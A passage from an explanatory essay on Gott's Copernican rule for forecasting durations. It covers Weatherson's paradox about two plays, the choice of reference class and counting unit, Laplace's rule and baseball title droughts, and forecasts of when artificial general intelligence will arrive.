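More strangely, the same steps imply that two plays that opened on the same night are certain to close at the same time, because each must still be running whenever the other is. Applied to pairs, the rule also gives zero probability to an older show closing before a younger one, yet this happened among Gott's own shows. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* was 24 days old in May 1993 and outlived both *Oleanna* and *The Will Rogers Follies*, which had opened months or years earlier. The seven shows whose dates appear earlier make 21 pairs, and the older show closed first in five of them.

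### What independence requires

If nothing links the two plays, the chance that both survive is the product of their separate chances:

*xy*/((*x* + *z*)(*y* + *z*)).

In the example this is 37.5 per cent, not 50. Giving the pair some other age would not rescue the rule. For a thing of age *u*, the rule's survival chance is *u*/(*u* + *z*), and one divided by that chance is 1 + *z*/*u*, which rises in a straight line as *z* grows. For two independent plays, one divided by the joint chance is

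(1 + *z*/*x*)(1 + *z*/*y*) = 1 + *z*(1/*x* + 1/*y*) + *z*²/(*xy*).

The *z*² term bends the line, so no single age fits at every *z*. In the example, the pair's chance of surviving the first few weeks is close to that of one thing aged 7.5 weeks. Over 100 weeks, though, the pair has a 2 per cent chance of surviving, compared with 7 per cent for the single thing.

Under Gott's rule, A has one chance in 30 of closing in a given week and B has one in 10. If the plays are independent, these rates add, so the time when both are running should end at a rate of four in 30 per week. The rule gives only B's rate, as if A could not close while B was open. The rule therefore cannot hold for each of two independent things and also for the pair.

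Weatherson's three probabilities can be consistent if the plays are linked so that A always outlasts B. Tom Bozzo, a commenter on the post, pointed out that such a link is not absurd in itself, but that assuming one conflicts with knowing nothing about the plays. The link would also have to be as strong as possible, because the rule gives the pair the highest chance of survival that the separate chances allow.

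A similar problem arises for things that continue as long as any one of their parts does. At least one of the two plays has been running for *x* weeks, so the rule gives the same 75 per cent chance that at least one will still be running as it gives for A alone. If the plays are independent, the chance is 87.5 per cent. Human spaceflight is similar, because it continues while any country is still sending people into space. China launched its first astronaut in 2003, but the rule still counts the age of human spaceflight from 1961, so a new national programme doesn't improve its predicted prospects.

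Two of Gott's real forecasts were linked. By 27 May 1993 the Democrats had controlled the US House of Representatives for 14,024 days and the Senate for 2,336 days. He forecast each separately, and the party lost both 586 days later, within both 95 per cent ranges. He counts these as two successes, but a single set of elections ended both majorities. A forecaster has to know how American elections work to see the link, because it can't be worked out from the ages of the majorities.

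### Which of the three facts may use the rule?

Weatherson's readers disagreed about which step to reject. One, who signed as gus, appealed to the 1/*T* prior behind the rule. If the lengths of A's and B's runs each have that prior, the length of time both are running cannot have it too. He concluded that the rule applies to A and to B separately but not to the pair.

Weatherson asked why the pair should be the exception, since every fact can be joined to another to make a pair. If knowing this is enough to block the rule, the rule never applies to anything. If it isn't, the rule leads to the absurd certainty about A. He called the choice "either vacuity or absurdity". Gus replied that "both are running" implies "A is running" but not the reverse.

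That is a reason to treat the pair differently, but it does not establish which facts are simple enough for the rule. A play is also a combination, since it runs only while it has a theatre, a cast and enough money. Gus conceded this when he wrote that most events arise from thousands of factors, so the 1/*T* prior would be far off for the whole even if it suited each factor. On his account, the rule would suit very few of the things Gott applies it to.

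Another commenter, leederick, took the opposite view, that the rule applies only to the pair. He argued that someone who sees both plays cannot have arrived before B opened, so they have not arrived at a random moment in A's whole run. Gus objected that someone else watching B can hardly stop a person watching A from using the rule.

A simple case shows that each of them is partly right. Suppose every play runs for exactly 100 weeks, and you arrive at a random moment without knowing how long any play has been running. Play A has an even chance of being in the first half of its run, as Gus would expect. Now you learn only that A opened before B.

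| Forecast | Chance, knowing only that A is older | Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A will double its age | 25% | 50% |
| B will double its age | 75% | 50% |
| The time both have been running will double | 50% | 50% |

As leederick argued, the rule is right about the pair and wrong about each play. But it succeeds with the pair in the same way that it succeeded with Caves's dogs of unknown age. If you learn that A is 60 weeks old and B is 20, the pair is certain to double its age, because both plays will run for another 40 weeks. Weatherson's contradiction appears when a forecaster takes averages that hold for different sets of moments and applies them all to plays whose ages are known. His argument therefore supports Caves's objection, with the advantage that it needs no information about how long plays usually last.

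### Three bets

Weatherson began his post by offering bets against the rule, and he admitted that this was a form of mockery. At least part of each bet can now be settled.

| Subject | Age in July 2007 | Forecast under Gott's rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The World Wide Web | About 15 years | 50% chance of lasting 15 more years | Still in use in 2026 |
| The iPhone | About 3 weeks | 50% chance of lasting 3 more weeks | Still on sale in 2026 |
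| More than 4 million people in Australia | About 100 years | 90% chance of lasting 11 more years, 50% of lasting 100 | About 25 million people in 2018 |

Weatherson put the Web's deadline at about 2025, although 15 years from 2007 is 2022. The Web has outlasted both dates. He would have won every bet that has come due. The longer Australian forecast runs until 2107.

The wins are weak evidence by themselves. If the three cases are independent, the rule gives a chance of about 22 per cent that all of them would last. Weatherson also chose the subjects, and one of them, the iPhone, had just gone on sale. The first commenter objected that the moment was special in every case. Weatherson partly accepted this for the iPhone but not for Australia. He added that if his ordinary knowledge of these things made the moment special, then he knew something special about almost everything, and the formula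 was useless.

The Australian bet also depends on a choice of threshold. Australia's population passed 20 million in late 2003, so by July 2007 it had been above that level for about three and a half years. The rule gave it a 24 per cent chance of staying above 20 million for another 11 years, and a 90 per cent chance of staying above 4 million. These forecasts don't contradict each other, because a population can fall below 20 million and stay above 4 million. But the 24 per cent forecast reflected how recently the population had passed 20 million, rather than any threat to Australia. A growing quantity has usually passed its latest round number recently, so a forecaster who chooses that number will tend to predict a fall back below it soon.

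### One ending with several beginnings

The *reference-class* problem is how to choose which set of cases a given case belongs to. For Gott's rule, the reference class also fixes the start date and the unit of counting. A play, a theatre and the whole of Broadway have different ages, but this doesn't create a conflict by itself, because a play can close while Broadway carries on. The problem becomes serious when the same event marks the end under several descriptions.

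Gott invited readers to forecast how long their current relationship would last. Suppose a couple met ten years ago, moved in together six years ago and married two years ago. If they part, all three arrangements end at the same time. The chance that they will still be together in ten years should not depend on which of these dates we count from, but under the rule it does.

| Counting from | Present age | Chance of ten more years | 95% range for future duration |
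|---|---|---|---|
| The day they met | 10 years | 50% | 3 months to 390 years |
| Moving in | 6 years | 37.5% | 8 weeks to 234 years |
| The wedding | 2 years | 17% | 19 days to 78 years |

Small disagreements about the start date change the forecast little. Gott counted the Soviet Union as 55 years old in 1977, counting from 1922. Counting from the 1917 revolution would have made it 60 and raised the lower limit of his range from about 17 months to about 18. The forecasts differ widely when the possible ages differ by a large factor, as they do for the couple.

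Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, replies that having many possible classes is not a problem, provided the forecaster constructs each one without bias. He warns that recent landmarks bias the choice of start date. His condition excludes some of the worst cases. Someone who counts from a striking event because it has just happened has placed the present near the beginning, as the wedding guest does. The condition would also exclude the iPhone in its third week, if Weatherson picked it for being new.

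The condition does not settle the couple's case. None of their dates is a recent landmark, and the timing of the question may be unrelated to any of them. Leederick's reasoning suggests that a forecaster who asks only married people should count from the wedding, because the question could not have come before it. But if the couple had a baby last month, by the same reasoning a forecaster who asks only married parents must count from the birth, and the rule then gives the couple less than a 1 per cent chance of ten more years together. Each further detail about the couple can move the start date closer to the present.

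### From minutes to births

Gott's rule has the scale invariance that Jaynes required, so changing from minutes to years does not affect it.

Other simple forecasting rules lack this property. Laplace's rule of succession says that after *n* trials without an event, the chance of the event on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, apply it to an imaginary region that has had no earthquake for a decade. Ada, a seismologist, treats the decade as one trial and calculates a two-thirds chance of no earthquake in the next decade. Her assistant Byron treats it as ten trials of a year each. He multiplies the ten yearly chances of no earthquake (11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21) and gets 11/21, or 52 per cent.

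If forecasters apply Laplace's rule to a decade without an event by dividing it into *N* trials, the chance of another decade without it is (*N* + 1)/(2*N* + 1), which approaches one half as the trials get shorter. Sevilla and Erdil recommend that limit for an event that has not yet happened. In that limit, after a time *T* without the event, the chance of a further time *t* without it is *T*/(*T* + *t*), which has the same form as Gott's rule.

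That repair works because every decade contains ten years, but the number of births in a year of human history is not fixed. Gott's reasoning applies to anything that comes in a numbered sequence, as he illustrates with a problem from Jeffreys. A traveller in an unfamiliar town boards the first tram he sees, which is number 100. If the trams are numbered from 1 upwards, the rule gives an even chance that the town has at least 200. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) notes that Gott also applied his argument to birth rank, a person's position in the order of all human births. The formula is the same, but it gives a very different forecast for the species than counting years does.

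Bostrom argues in *The Doomsday Argument* that birth rank is the correct measure for humanity, because the population has grown and most people born so far have lived late in the history of the species. He therefore replaces the calendar with a "population clock" that ticks once for each birth. With 60 billion births so far, Gott's 95 per cent range becomes 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion further births.

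To convert this to years, Bostrom supposes that the population levels out at 12 billion and that people live for 80 years, which gives 150 million births a year. The range is then about 10 to about 15,000 years, while Gott's own range is 5,100 to 7.8 million years. The next table also includes a clock that counts years of life, so longer lives carry more weight. This clock assumes that the people born so far lived for 30 years on average.

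| What the forecaster counts | Total so far | Added each year | Even chance of lasting another | Chance of lasting another 1,200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since the species began | 200,000 | 1 | 200,000 years | 99.4% |
| Births | 60 billion | 150 million | 400 years | 25% |
| Years of human life | 1.8 trillion | 12 billion | 150 years | 11% |

All three rows use Gott's rule and the same population facts. Counting in years makes extinction in the next 1,200 years very unlikely, while counting in births gives it a 75% chance. The forecast in births depends on a guess about the future population. If births fell to a million a year, the 180 billion births that take 1,200 years in Bostrom's example would take 180,000 years. Bostrom points out that the forecast would be compatible with millions of years of survival if the population were much smaller or people lived much longer.

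Counting births makes space colonisation look very unlikely. Bostrom reports that Gott put humanity's chance of colonising the galaxy at about one in a billion, because a galactic population would mean at least a billion times as many births in the future as in the past.

The general formula explains these differences. If *N*(*t*) is the count so far at age *t*, applying the rule to the count gives a chance of surviving a further time *z* of

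*N*(*t*)/*N*(*t* + *z*).

When Gott's rule is applied to births, the chance that a species of age *t* survives another *z* years equals *t*/(*t* + *z*) for every *z* only if the number of births per year is constant. If births per year rise in proportion to time, the count grows with the square of the species' age, and the species has a 25 per cent chance of doubling its age. If the count doubles every century, the species has an even chance of surviving each century, so its hazard rate is constant and it no longer seems more durable as it ages. Forecasters of AGI must likewise choose whether to count calendar years or some measure of research effort.

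The 1/*T* prior does not prevent this, even though it passes Goodman's test by treating a duration and its square alike. The rule also assumes that the moment of observation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the total span, and a probability spread evenly over years is spread unevenly over births.

One advantage of counting births is that the start date hardly matters. Moving the origin of the species from 200,000 to 300,000 years ago raises every limit based on elapsed time by half, but it adds few births because the earliest populations were small.

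### Does any principle select one description?

Gott's remark about polling all observers suggests the principle of counting the observers themselves. Bostrom's population clock does this for the human species. Applied consistently, the principle would also replace the Berlin Wall's age with its number of visitors so far, a figure Gott did not have in 1969. The principle also doesn't specify how to count observers. A forecaster could count every birth, every year of life or only the people old enough to ask the question, and these counts grow at different rates.

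Gott's advice about ships suggests a different principle. He counts a ship's successful voyages, presumably because a ship in dock faces few of the dangers of the sea. But he counts the human spaceflight programme in years, although accidents happen on flights. Years may be the better unit if the main threat is lack of money, since budgets are set by the calendar. Someone who knows what usually ends a thing can choose sensibly between such units, but is no longer in the state of ignorance for which Gott recommends the rule.

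*Invariant death* (2016), a paper about mortality curves, makes the connection between risk and units exact. It defines a natural clock for dying, on which each tick carries the same probability of death. The time on this clock is −log *S*, where *S* is the survival function. The clock runs at a constant rate for Caves's excited atom and faster each year for an old dog. For something that follows Gott's rule, it advances by the same amount each time the thing's age doubles.

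A forecaster has to know the survival function to build that clock, so it cannot make the rule work. Even if someone supplied the readings, applying Gott's rule to them would be a mistake. The risk per tick is constant, so a thing that has lasted many ticks is no more likely to survive the next one than a thing that has lasted few.

Pisaturo claims in *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* (2009) to have found an objective standard for choosing between time, population and other measures. He builds on a method that the statisticians Bruce Hill and Frank Coolen developed for predicting the next observation from earlier ones. In Hill's version, the next value is equally likely to fall into any gap between the values already seen, or beyond either end. This assumption is reasonable when the next observation is interchangeable with the previous ones. A forecaster who uses the method for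 the human species therefore has to judge, from facts about the world, whether coming years resemble past years more closely than coming births resemble past births.

Weatherson doubts that any such principle could derive a probability from ignorance. In a comment on Crooked Timber's follow-up post, he called his two plays a new paradox of indifference, in the tradition of puzzles like Goodman's. He wrote that giving something a probability of 0.5 requires reasons to think it as likely to happen as not, so it differs from having no idea whether it will happen. Leederick answered that Gott and his defenders are not claiming ignorance, since they assert that their position is not special, which excludes every uneven distribution.

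Leederick's defence describes Gott's reasoning well, but a distribution that is even in years is uneven in births. The claim that one's position is not special has no definite meaning until someone specifies the unit. Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, go further and argue that typicality in time, unlike typicality in space, can never be properly defined. They consider the notion "necessarily somewhat vague and restricted", but do not conclude that we live at an unusual time.

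The restriction doesn't resolve every case. If a geyser erupts at a steady rate, a visitor can measure the eruption's age in minutes or in litres, and Gott's rule gives the same forecast. If the flow strengthens as the eruption goes on, the rule predicts a shorter remaining time from litres than from minutes, and the visitor has to decide which measure to use.

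## Baseball title droughts: waiting for an event that has not happened

Gott's rule forecasts when a thing will end. It can also forecast when an event will happen, by treating the wait for the event as the thing that ends. In 1996 Glanz, a Chicago White Sox fan, asked Gott when the club would next win the World Series, the annual championship of North American baseball. The club had last won in 1917, so the wait was 79 years old. Gott gave a 95 per cent chance that the club would not win in the next two years but would win before the year 5077, if it still existed by then.

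### Two Chicago clubs

The White Sox won in 2005. Three years later, Caves calculated how likely a win that early was under Gott's rule. Under the rule, the chance that a wait of age *t* ends within a further *z* is *z*/(*t* + *z*). With *t* = 79 years and *z* = 9 years, that is 9/88, or 10 per cent. Caves compared this with the simplest alternative, in which each of the 30 major-league clubs has the same chance every year. A club's chance of winning at least one title in nine seasons is then 1 − (29/30)^9, or 26 per cent.

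Caves made the same comparison for Chicago's other club, the Cubs, who in June 2008 had not won a title since 1908. Gott's rule gave them an even chance of going another 99 years without one. If all clubs have equal chances each year, the probability is (29/30)^99, or 3.5 per cent. Caves called equal chances a reasonable assumption, without claiming it was the right one, and noted that it gives a very different answer from Gott's rule.

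The Cubs won the title in 2016. *MLB's longest active title droughts* (2025), a list on the league's website, puts their wait at 107 years and the White Sox's at 87. Gott's rule had given the Cubs an 8 per cent chance of winning by 2016, compared with 26 per cent if every team had an equal chance each year. Both teams' titles fell inside Gott's wide 95 per cent ranges.

Two clubs picked by a fan and a critic make a poor sample, but the league's list allows a slightly better test. In 1996 only three clubs had waited more than 50 years: the two from Chicago and the Boston Red Sox, who had last won in 1918 and won again in 2004. All three won within 20 years. If their chances were independent, the probability of this was 0.8 per cent under Gott's rule and 12 per cent under equal chances. Cleveland, which had waited 48 years in 1996, is still waiting in 2026. The probability of that was 62 per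 cent under Gott's rule and 36 per cent under equal chances. Together, the results for the four clubs favour equal chances by about nine to one, but this evidence is only suggestive.

### A yearly chance that nobody knows

The equal-chance method assumes that the forecaster knows how likely a title is each year. Two centuries ago, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace solved the problem for a yearly chance that is constant but unknown. His answer is almost exactly Gott's rule, although he made no assumption about the moment of observation.

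Call the unknown yearly chance *p*. Laplace's starting point, set out by Laplace (1902), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the English translation of an essay of 1814, is that *p* is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. A club with yearly chance *p* goes *n* seasons without a title with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The average of this over all values of *p* is 1/(*n* + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of going *n* + *m* seasons without a title is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of *m* more titleless seasons after *n* of them:

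P(*m* more | *n* so far) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

With *m* = 1, the chance that the wait continues is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the chance that it ends next season is 1/(*n* + 2), which is the rule of succession. For longer forecasts, the formula is Gott's rule with one season added to the age. After 79 titleless seasons, it gives the White Sox a 10.1 per cent chance of winning a title in the next nine, compared with 10.2 per cent under Gott's rule. After 99 titleless seasons, it gives the Cubs a 50.3 per cent chance of another 99 without a title.

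The derivation does not depend on when or why somebody asks the question. A fan who has followed the club since 1917 gets the same answer as a stranger who reads about the drought by chance, just as Caves's park ranger and visitor should agree about the geyser. Baseball also avoids the difficulty that Ada and Byron had with their earthquakes, because it has a natural trial, the annual World Series. Since 1905, only the strike season of 1994 has gone without one.

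Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He counted 5,000 years of recorded history, or 1,826,213 days, on each of which the Sun had risen. His rule gives odds of 1,826,214 to one that the Sun will rise tomorrow. But he immediately added that the odds are "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what causes the days and seasons. Like Gott, he meant his rule for people who know only how often something has happened.

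### The same result in continuous time

Many waits do not divide into seasons, so Ord works out a version for continuous time in his paper on the Lindy effect, the tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures. The effect is named after a New York delicatessen where, according to a 1964 magazine article, people debated comedians' careers.

The effect has a weak form, in which the expected future duration grows with age, and two exact forms. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot wrote that an author's collected works will on average continue for as long again as they already have. In Gott's rule, the median future duration equals the present age. These exact forms are incompatible, because if the average future duration always equals the present age, the survival function falls as 1/*t*² and the chance of doubling in age is 25 per cent, not the 50 per cent that Gott's rule gives.

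Ord begins with a thing whose hazard rate *k* never changes. Its survival function is e^(−*kt*), the same as for Caves's excited atom, so its age says nothing about its future. Now suppose that the forecaster does not know *k* and considers every value between 0 and some maximum *K* equally likely. The chance of surviving to time *t* is the average of e^(−*kt*) over that range:

*S*(*t*) = (1/*K*) ∫₀ᴷ e^(−*kt*) d*k* = (1 − e^(−*Kt*))/(*Kt*).

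As *t* grows, e^(−*Kt*) soon becomes negligible, leaving 1/(*Kt*). The chance that a thing of age *t* lasts a further *z* is *S*(*t* + *z*)/*S*(*t*), which approaches *t*/(*t* + *z*). The maximum *K* cancels out, so two forecasters who disagree about it eventually both make Gott's forecast.

The chance that a drought will double in age quickly approaches 50 per cent as the drought gets older. The exact chance is *S*(2*t*)/*S*(*t*) = (1 + e^(−*Kt*))/2, where *K* is the highest possible hazard rate. If *K* is one in 15 per year, the chance is 68 per cent at an age of 15 years, 52 per cent at 45 and 50.3 per cent at 79.

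This gives Gott's rule a better foundation than either of its Bayesian derivations. A survival function that falls as 1/*t* corresponds to the 1/*T*² prior that Caves and Olum identified, but here the prior follows from a belief about hazard rates. The probabilities also add up to 1, because the maximum rate keeps very short durations from having infinite weight. However, the result depends on an assumption about the world, that the hazard rate is roughly constant and could be anywhere down to zero.

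### What the observer learns

Even if a drought has the same chance of ending every season, a forecaster who doesn't know that chance will expect the drought to last longer the older it gets. Suppose a club wins the title in either one season out of 10 or one out of 100, and you think the two rates equally likely. You would put its chance of winning next season at 5.5 per cent. The club then goes 40 seasons without a title. The chance of that is 1.5 per cent at the higher rate and 67 per cent at the lower one, so the odds are now 45 to 1 that the club has the lower rate. Your estimate for next season drops to 1.2 per cent.

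The club plays no worse in its forty-first season than in its first. As Ord writes, "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." He draws the same contrast with radioactive isotopes. A physicist who knows which isotope a sample contains learns nothing from how long an atom has already lasted, but someone who does not know has good reason to think that an atom that has lasted a year is of a stable kind.

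The same arithmetic applies to a population whose members actually have different hazard rates, and the most fragile go first, as insecure leaders do. Ord's examples of the survivors are books that people still want to buy and buildings made of better materials. A falling hazard rate in the records is therefore not enough to show that anything has grown stronger. The essayist Nassim Taleb had attributed the Lindy effect to robustness that increases with age, but Ord shows that the effect can appear even in things that are wearing out.

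To do so, he lets the hazard rate rise as a power of age, *k* × *t*^β, with *k* again spread evenly between 0 and *K*. The probability of surviving to age *t* then falls as 1/*t*^(β+1) at large *t*. If the hazard rate rises in proportion to age (β = 1), an old thing has a 25 per cent chance of reaching twice its current age, half the chance that Gott's rule gives. The expected future still grows with age, because long survival is evidence that *k* is small, and this outweighs the effect of the rising hazard rate.

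### Where the effect fades

Ord identifies two conditions that stop the effect. The first is that the forecaster is certain the rate exceeds some minimum. Gott's rule emerges only if the rate might be arbitrarily close to zero, because after a long wait the forecast depends almost entirely on the smallest rates still considered possible. With a minimum rate, the chance of survival eventually falls exponentially, as it would at a known constant rate, and further waiting stops changing the forecast. If the minimum is one in 60 per year, for example, the median remaining wait can never exceed 42 years, however long the wait has already been. Gott's rule would give a wait that has lasted 1,000 years a median of another 1,000.

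The second condition concerns hazard rates that rise exponentially. Suppose a rate of unknown size doubles every eight years, roughly like the death rate of human adults. At great ages, the chance of lasting another eight years settles at one half and no longer depends on age, because the rate grows too fast for uncertainty about its size to offset the growth. Ord suggests this is one reason human lifespans do not follow the Lindy effect, and it would explain Caves's old dogs equally well.

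A falling hazard rate can also be temporary. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) analyses a mixture of two kinds of thing, one with a constant hazard rate and one whose rate starts at zero and rises with age. The combined rate falls at first because the first kind drops out faster, leaving a larger share of the second, whose rate is still low. It rises later as the survivors age. A forecaster who watched only the early period would see Gott's pattern and would be wrong to expect it to continue.

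In the other direction, Ord discusses a mechanism of Taleb's that makes old things last longer than Gott's rule predicts. All things start equally robust, their robustness drifts up or down at random, and each ends when its robustness falls to some minimum. The median remaining lifetime is then three times the present age. Gott's rule is one of several results, and which one applies depends on how the rate behaves.

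### What a drought teaches about a baseball club

Laplace's assumption that any yearly chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely fits baseball badly. It implies that a new club should expect to win the title every other year. The rule of succession gives last year's champion a 1/2 chance of winning again, and gives the champions of the two previous years, if they were different clubs, chances of 1/3 and 1/4. These three chances add up to more than 1, even before counting the 27 other clubs.

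A club's average yearly chance of winning the title is one in 30, because 30 clubs compete for it. A forecaster can build an expected rate into the rule of succession from the start, as the researcher Tom Davidson did in 2021 when he applied the rule to artificial general intelligence. But for a club with a very long drought, the average alone makes little difference to the forecast. The middle two rows of this table describe beliefs with the same average but different minimums.

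| Belief about the club's yearly chance | White Sox win by 2005 | Cubs go 99 more years without a title |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 (Laplace) | 10% | 50% |
| Anything from 0 to 1 in 15 | 10% | 50% |
| Anything from 1 in 60 to 1 in 20 | 21% | 10% |
| Exactly 1 in 30 | 26% | 3.5% |

The forecasts change when the forecaster rules out rates near zero, which is Ord's first condition. The case against using Gott's rule for the Cubs depends on this condition. In the third row, the Cubs' median further wait in 2008 is 28 years, compared with 99 under Gott's rule. A club with a fixed yearly chance of winning would have an even chance of going 99 more years without a title only if its yearly chance were about one in 143, less than a quarter of the average.

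The Cubs' record seems to suggest that a club can be bad for a very long time. Gray (2011), in *Why A Curse Need Not Be Invoked To Explain The Cubs’ Woes*, calculated that a club with the same chance as every other club each year would have only about a 1 in 220 chance of winning none of the 101 World Series from 1909 to 2010. The probability is so low partly because there were only 16 major-league clubs until 1961, so an average club had a 1 in 16 chance each year.

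But Gray argues that this is the wrong calculation, because people chose the Cubs after seeing their drought. He simulated baseball history 100,000 times with equal chances for all clubs, and in 8.7 per cent of the runs at least one of the 16 original clubs had a drought that long. When he gave three dominant clubs four, three and two times each other club's chance throughout, the figure rose to 24.3 per cent. Even in that version, an ordinary club in a 16-club league wins 4.5 per cent of titles, which is nearly three quarters of an equal share and well above the share Gott's forecast requires.

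Gray's simulations show that it is not surprising for some team to have a long drought, but they do not rule out that the Cubs were a poor club for much of the century. The forecast depends more on whether a poor club stays poor. Laplace described the problem with a coin. If a coin lands heads more often than tails, you may suspect that it is biased and expect more heads. But if someone changes the coin before every throw, the earlier throws give no information about the next.

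A baseball club's chance of winning a title changes gradually. Caves lists the length of a player's career and the turnover of owners and managers, all far shorter than 99 years, and he told Glanz that it would be a mistake to assume that a club that was wretched for 10 or 20 years would be wretched for 3,000. *How often does the best team win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) makes it possible to measure how fast clubs change, because it uses betting odds from the 2006 to 2016 seasons to estimate each team's strength from week to week in the four major North American sports. Baseball teams differ little in strength. On neutral ground, a team near the top of the range would beat an average one about 58 per cent of the time, and a team near the bottom would beat it about 41 per cent of the time.

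They also found that a baseball team carries only about 62 per cent of its strength or weakness, measured against the league average, into the next season. If that continues, 9 per cent remains after five seasons and less than 1 per cent after ten. The Cubs' failures in the 1920s were therefore almost useless for forecasting their chances in 2008. This return towards the average also rules out Taleb's random drift, in which a thing's robustness has no tendency to return to normal. Because the model pulls every team towards the same average, it could miss a permanent handicap such as a small home market, though that would hardly apply to Chicago.

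If the length of a drought is such weak evidence of when it will end, better evidence should outweigh it, and in 2016 it did. Before the season began, every statistical projection and the Las Vegas bookmakers made the Cubs favourites, according to Sports Illustrated's *2016 MLB season preview* (2016). The fan site Cubbies Crib's *Chicago Cubs FanGraphs predicts a 99 win Cubs season* (2015) reported a 15 per cent chance of winning the title, based on projections of each player's contribution. Just before the play-offs, *A series of possibilities* (2016), from the Chicago radio station WBEZ, put the chance at about one in four.

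| Evidence used | Chance of a Cubs title in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Length of the drought, under Gott's rule | 0.9% |
| Number of clubs | 3.3% |
| Players' projected performance, December 2015 | 15% |
| Favourites entering the play-offs, October 2016 | about 25% |

Even the last forecast gave the Cubs less than an even chance of winning, so their win does not prove that forecast right. But the figure based on the drought is less than a twentieth of the estimates from people who looked at the players and the season's results. Caves wrote in 2008 that current information about a thing usually matters more than a carefully formulated prior, and the Cubs are a good example.

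### Clubs that have never won

The White Sox and the Cubs had both won the World Series before, so a title was clearly possible for them. Other waits are for an event that has never happened and might be impossible. Laplace's rule gives zero probability to the event never happening, because the probability of no event in the next *m* trials, after *n* trials without one, is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which shrinks towards zero as *m* grows. Gott's rule also gives zero probability to the event never happening.

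*J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* discusses an alternative by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that gives this possibility a positive probability. After *n* trials without the event, the chance of another without it becomes

(*n* + 1)(*n* + 3)/(*n* + 2)².

The same formula follows from starting with an even chance that the event is impossible and otherwise reasoning like Laplace. After *n* trials without the event, the probability that it is impossible rises to (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The prior is proper, so it avoids the trouble that Gott's improper prior has with things that might last for ever, but it makes the probability of "never" rise very quickly.

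The Milwaukee Brewers had played 57 seasons without a title by the end of 2025. Someone following Haldane's rule would already have been 98 per cent sure that they could not win one, and would have put their chance for 2026 at one in 3,481. Laplace's rule would have given one in 59, and assuming that every team had an equal chance would have given one in 30. The Brewers won the World Series in October 2026, as reported in CBS News' *Milwaukee Brewers beat Tampa Bay Rays in 5 games* (2026).

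A sensible forecaster would not have given the Brewers an even chance of being unable to win a title, because 25 of the 29 other clubs in their league had won at least once. When an event has never happened to anyone, the forecaster has no similar cases to compare it with, and has to decide how likely it is to be possible before counting any trials.

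## The years without AGI: what Gott's rule predicts

Creating artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an event of this kind. Davidson, in his 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, uses the term to mean computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost.

Gott's rule can forecast the wait for AGI only if the wait is still going on, and some people think it is over. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that researchers disagreed and that some proposed new ways to measure AGI. By Davidson's demanding definition, the wait continues. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a November 2026 test of six leading models on tasks from the group's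 own work. None met the standard the group expects of its employees.

### Turchin's two forecasts

Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophic risks, applied the rule to AGI in a 2015 forum post, *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*. He dated AI research from 1950, which made it 65 years old. The rule therefore gave an even chance of AGI by 2080 and a 95 per cent chance within about 1,300 years. He called this "a rather vague prediction" that few people would dispute.

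He then measured the time without AGI by the amount of research done instead of the number of years, much as Bostrom's population clock counts births. He cited figures showing that the number of AI publications at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995, then grew by about 50 per cent every five years until 2010. Turchin used a doubling time of five years, partly because of the recent boom in neural networks. At that rate, the next five years would produce as much research as all previous years together, so the rule gave an even chance of AGI by 2020. He put the chance of AGI within 15 to 20 years at 95 per cent, and concluded that it would almost certainly exist before 2035.

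The arithmetic is slightly off. The chance that the wait continues halves every five years, so it takes nearly 22 years to fall to 5 per cent. The choice of growth rate matters more. At 50 per cent every five years, the later of the two rates he quoted, the doubling time is about eight and a half years, which would have moved the date for an even chance to 2024 and the date for a 95 per cent chance to about 2052.

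Turchin (2021) repeats the exercise with data up to 2018 in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*. Counting from 1951, he gives an even chance of AGI by 2085. He then supposes that the number of researchers has recently grown tenfold, so that the next 67 years' worth of research takes only about seven years and the date moves forward to 2025. This treats the growth as a single jump. If the number of researchers kept growing tenfold every decade, the total research done would double every three years, and the even chance would fall in 2021.

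A 2019 answer in an online discussion counted 62 full years without AGI from 1956 and gave an even chance of AGI in the next 62. It divided 50 per cent by 62 to get 0.81 per cent a year, but Gott's rule gives 1.6 per cent for the first year and less for each later one.

Turchin found it interesting that his 2015 date agreed with other predictions, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2029. But someone who can choose both the start date and the unit will easily match some prediction. The writer Gwern parodies this with two calculations about the people who make doomsday arguments, which give the dates 2041 and 2043, and he attributes their agreement to "divine benevolence".

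### The forecast at the end of 2026

The usual starting date for AI research is 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name. At the end of 2026, the wait for AGI has lasted 70 years. Gott's rule gives an even chance that AGI will arrive by 2096 and a 95 per cent chance that it will take between 1.8 and 2,730 more years, which puts its arrival between late 2028 and 4756.

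Other starting dates are easy to defend. A commenter on Turchin's 2015 post suggests 2000, as roughly when computers became powerful enough for AGI, but admits that this is circular because nobody knows how much power AGI needs. Turchin's 2021 paper gives 2012 as the accepted start of the deep learning revolution, when large neural networks began to outperform other methods by a wide margin.

Research can also be counted in several ways. The number of AI publications a year rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, so output doubled about every eight years rather than every five. Machine-learning papers on the main preprint server are growing by 18 per cent a year, according to the economics blog paulgp, so they double in just over four years. Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added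 each quarter doubles every nine months.

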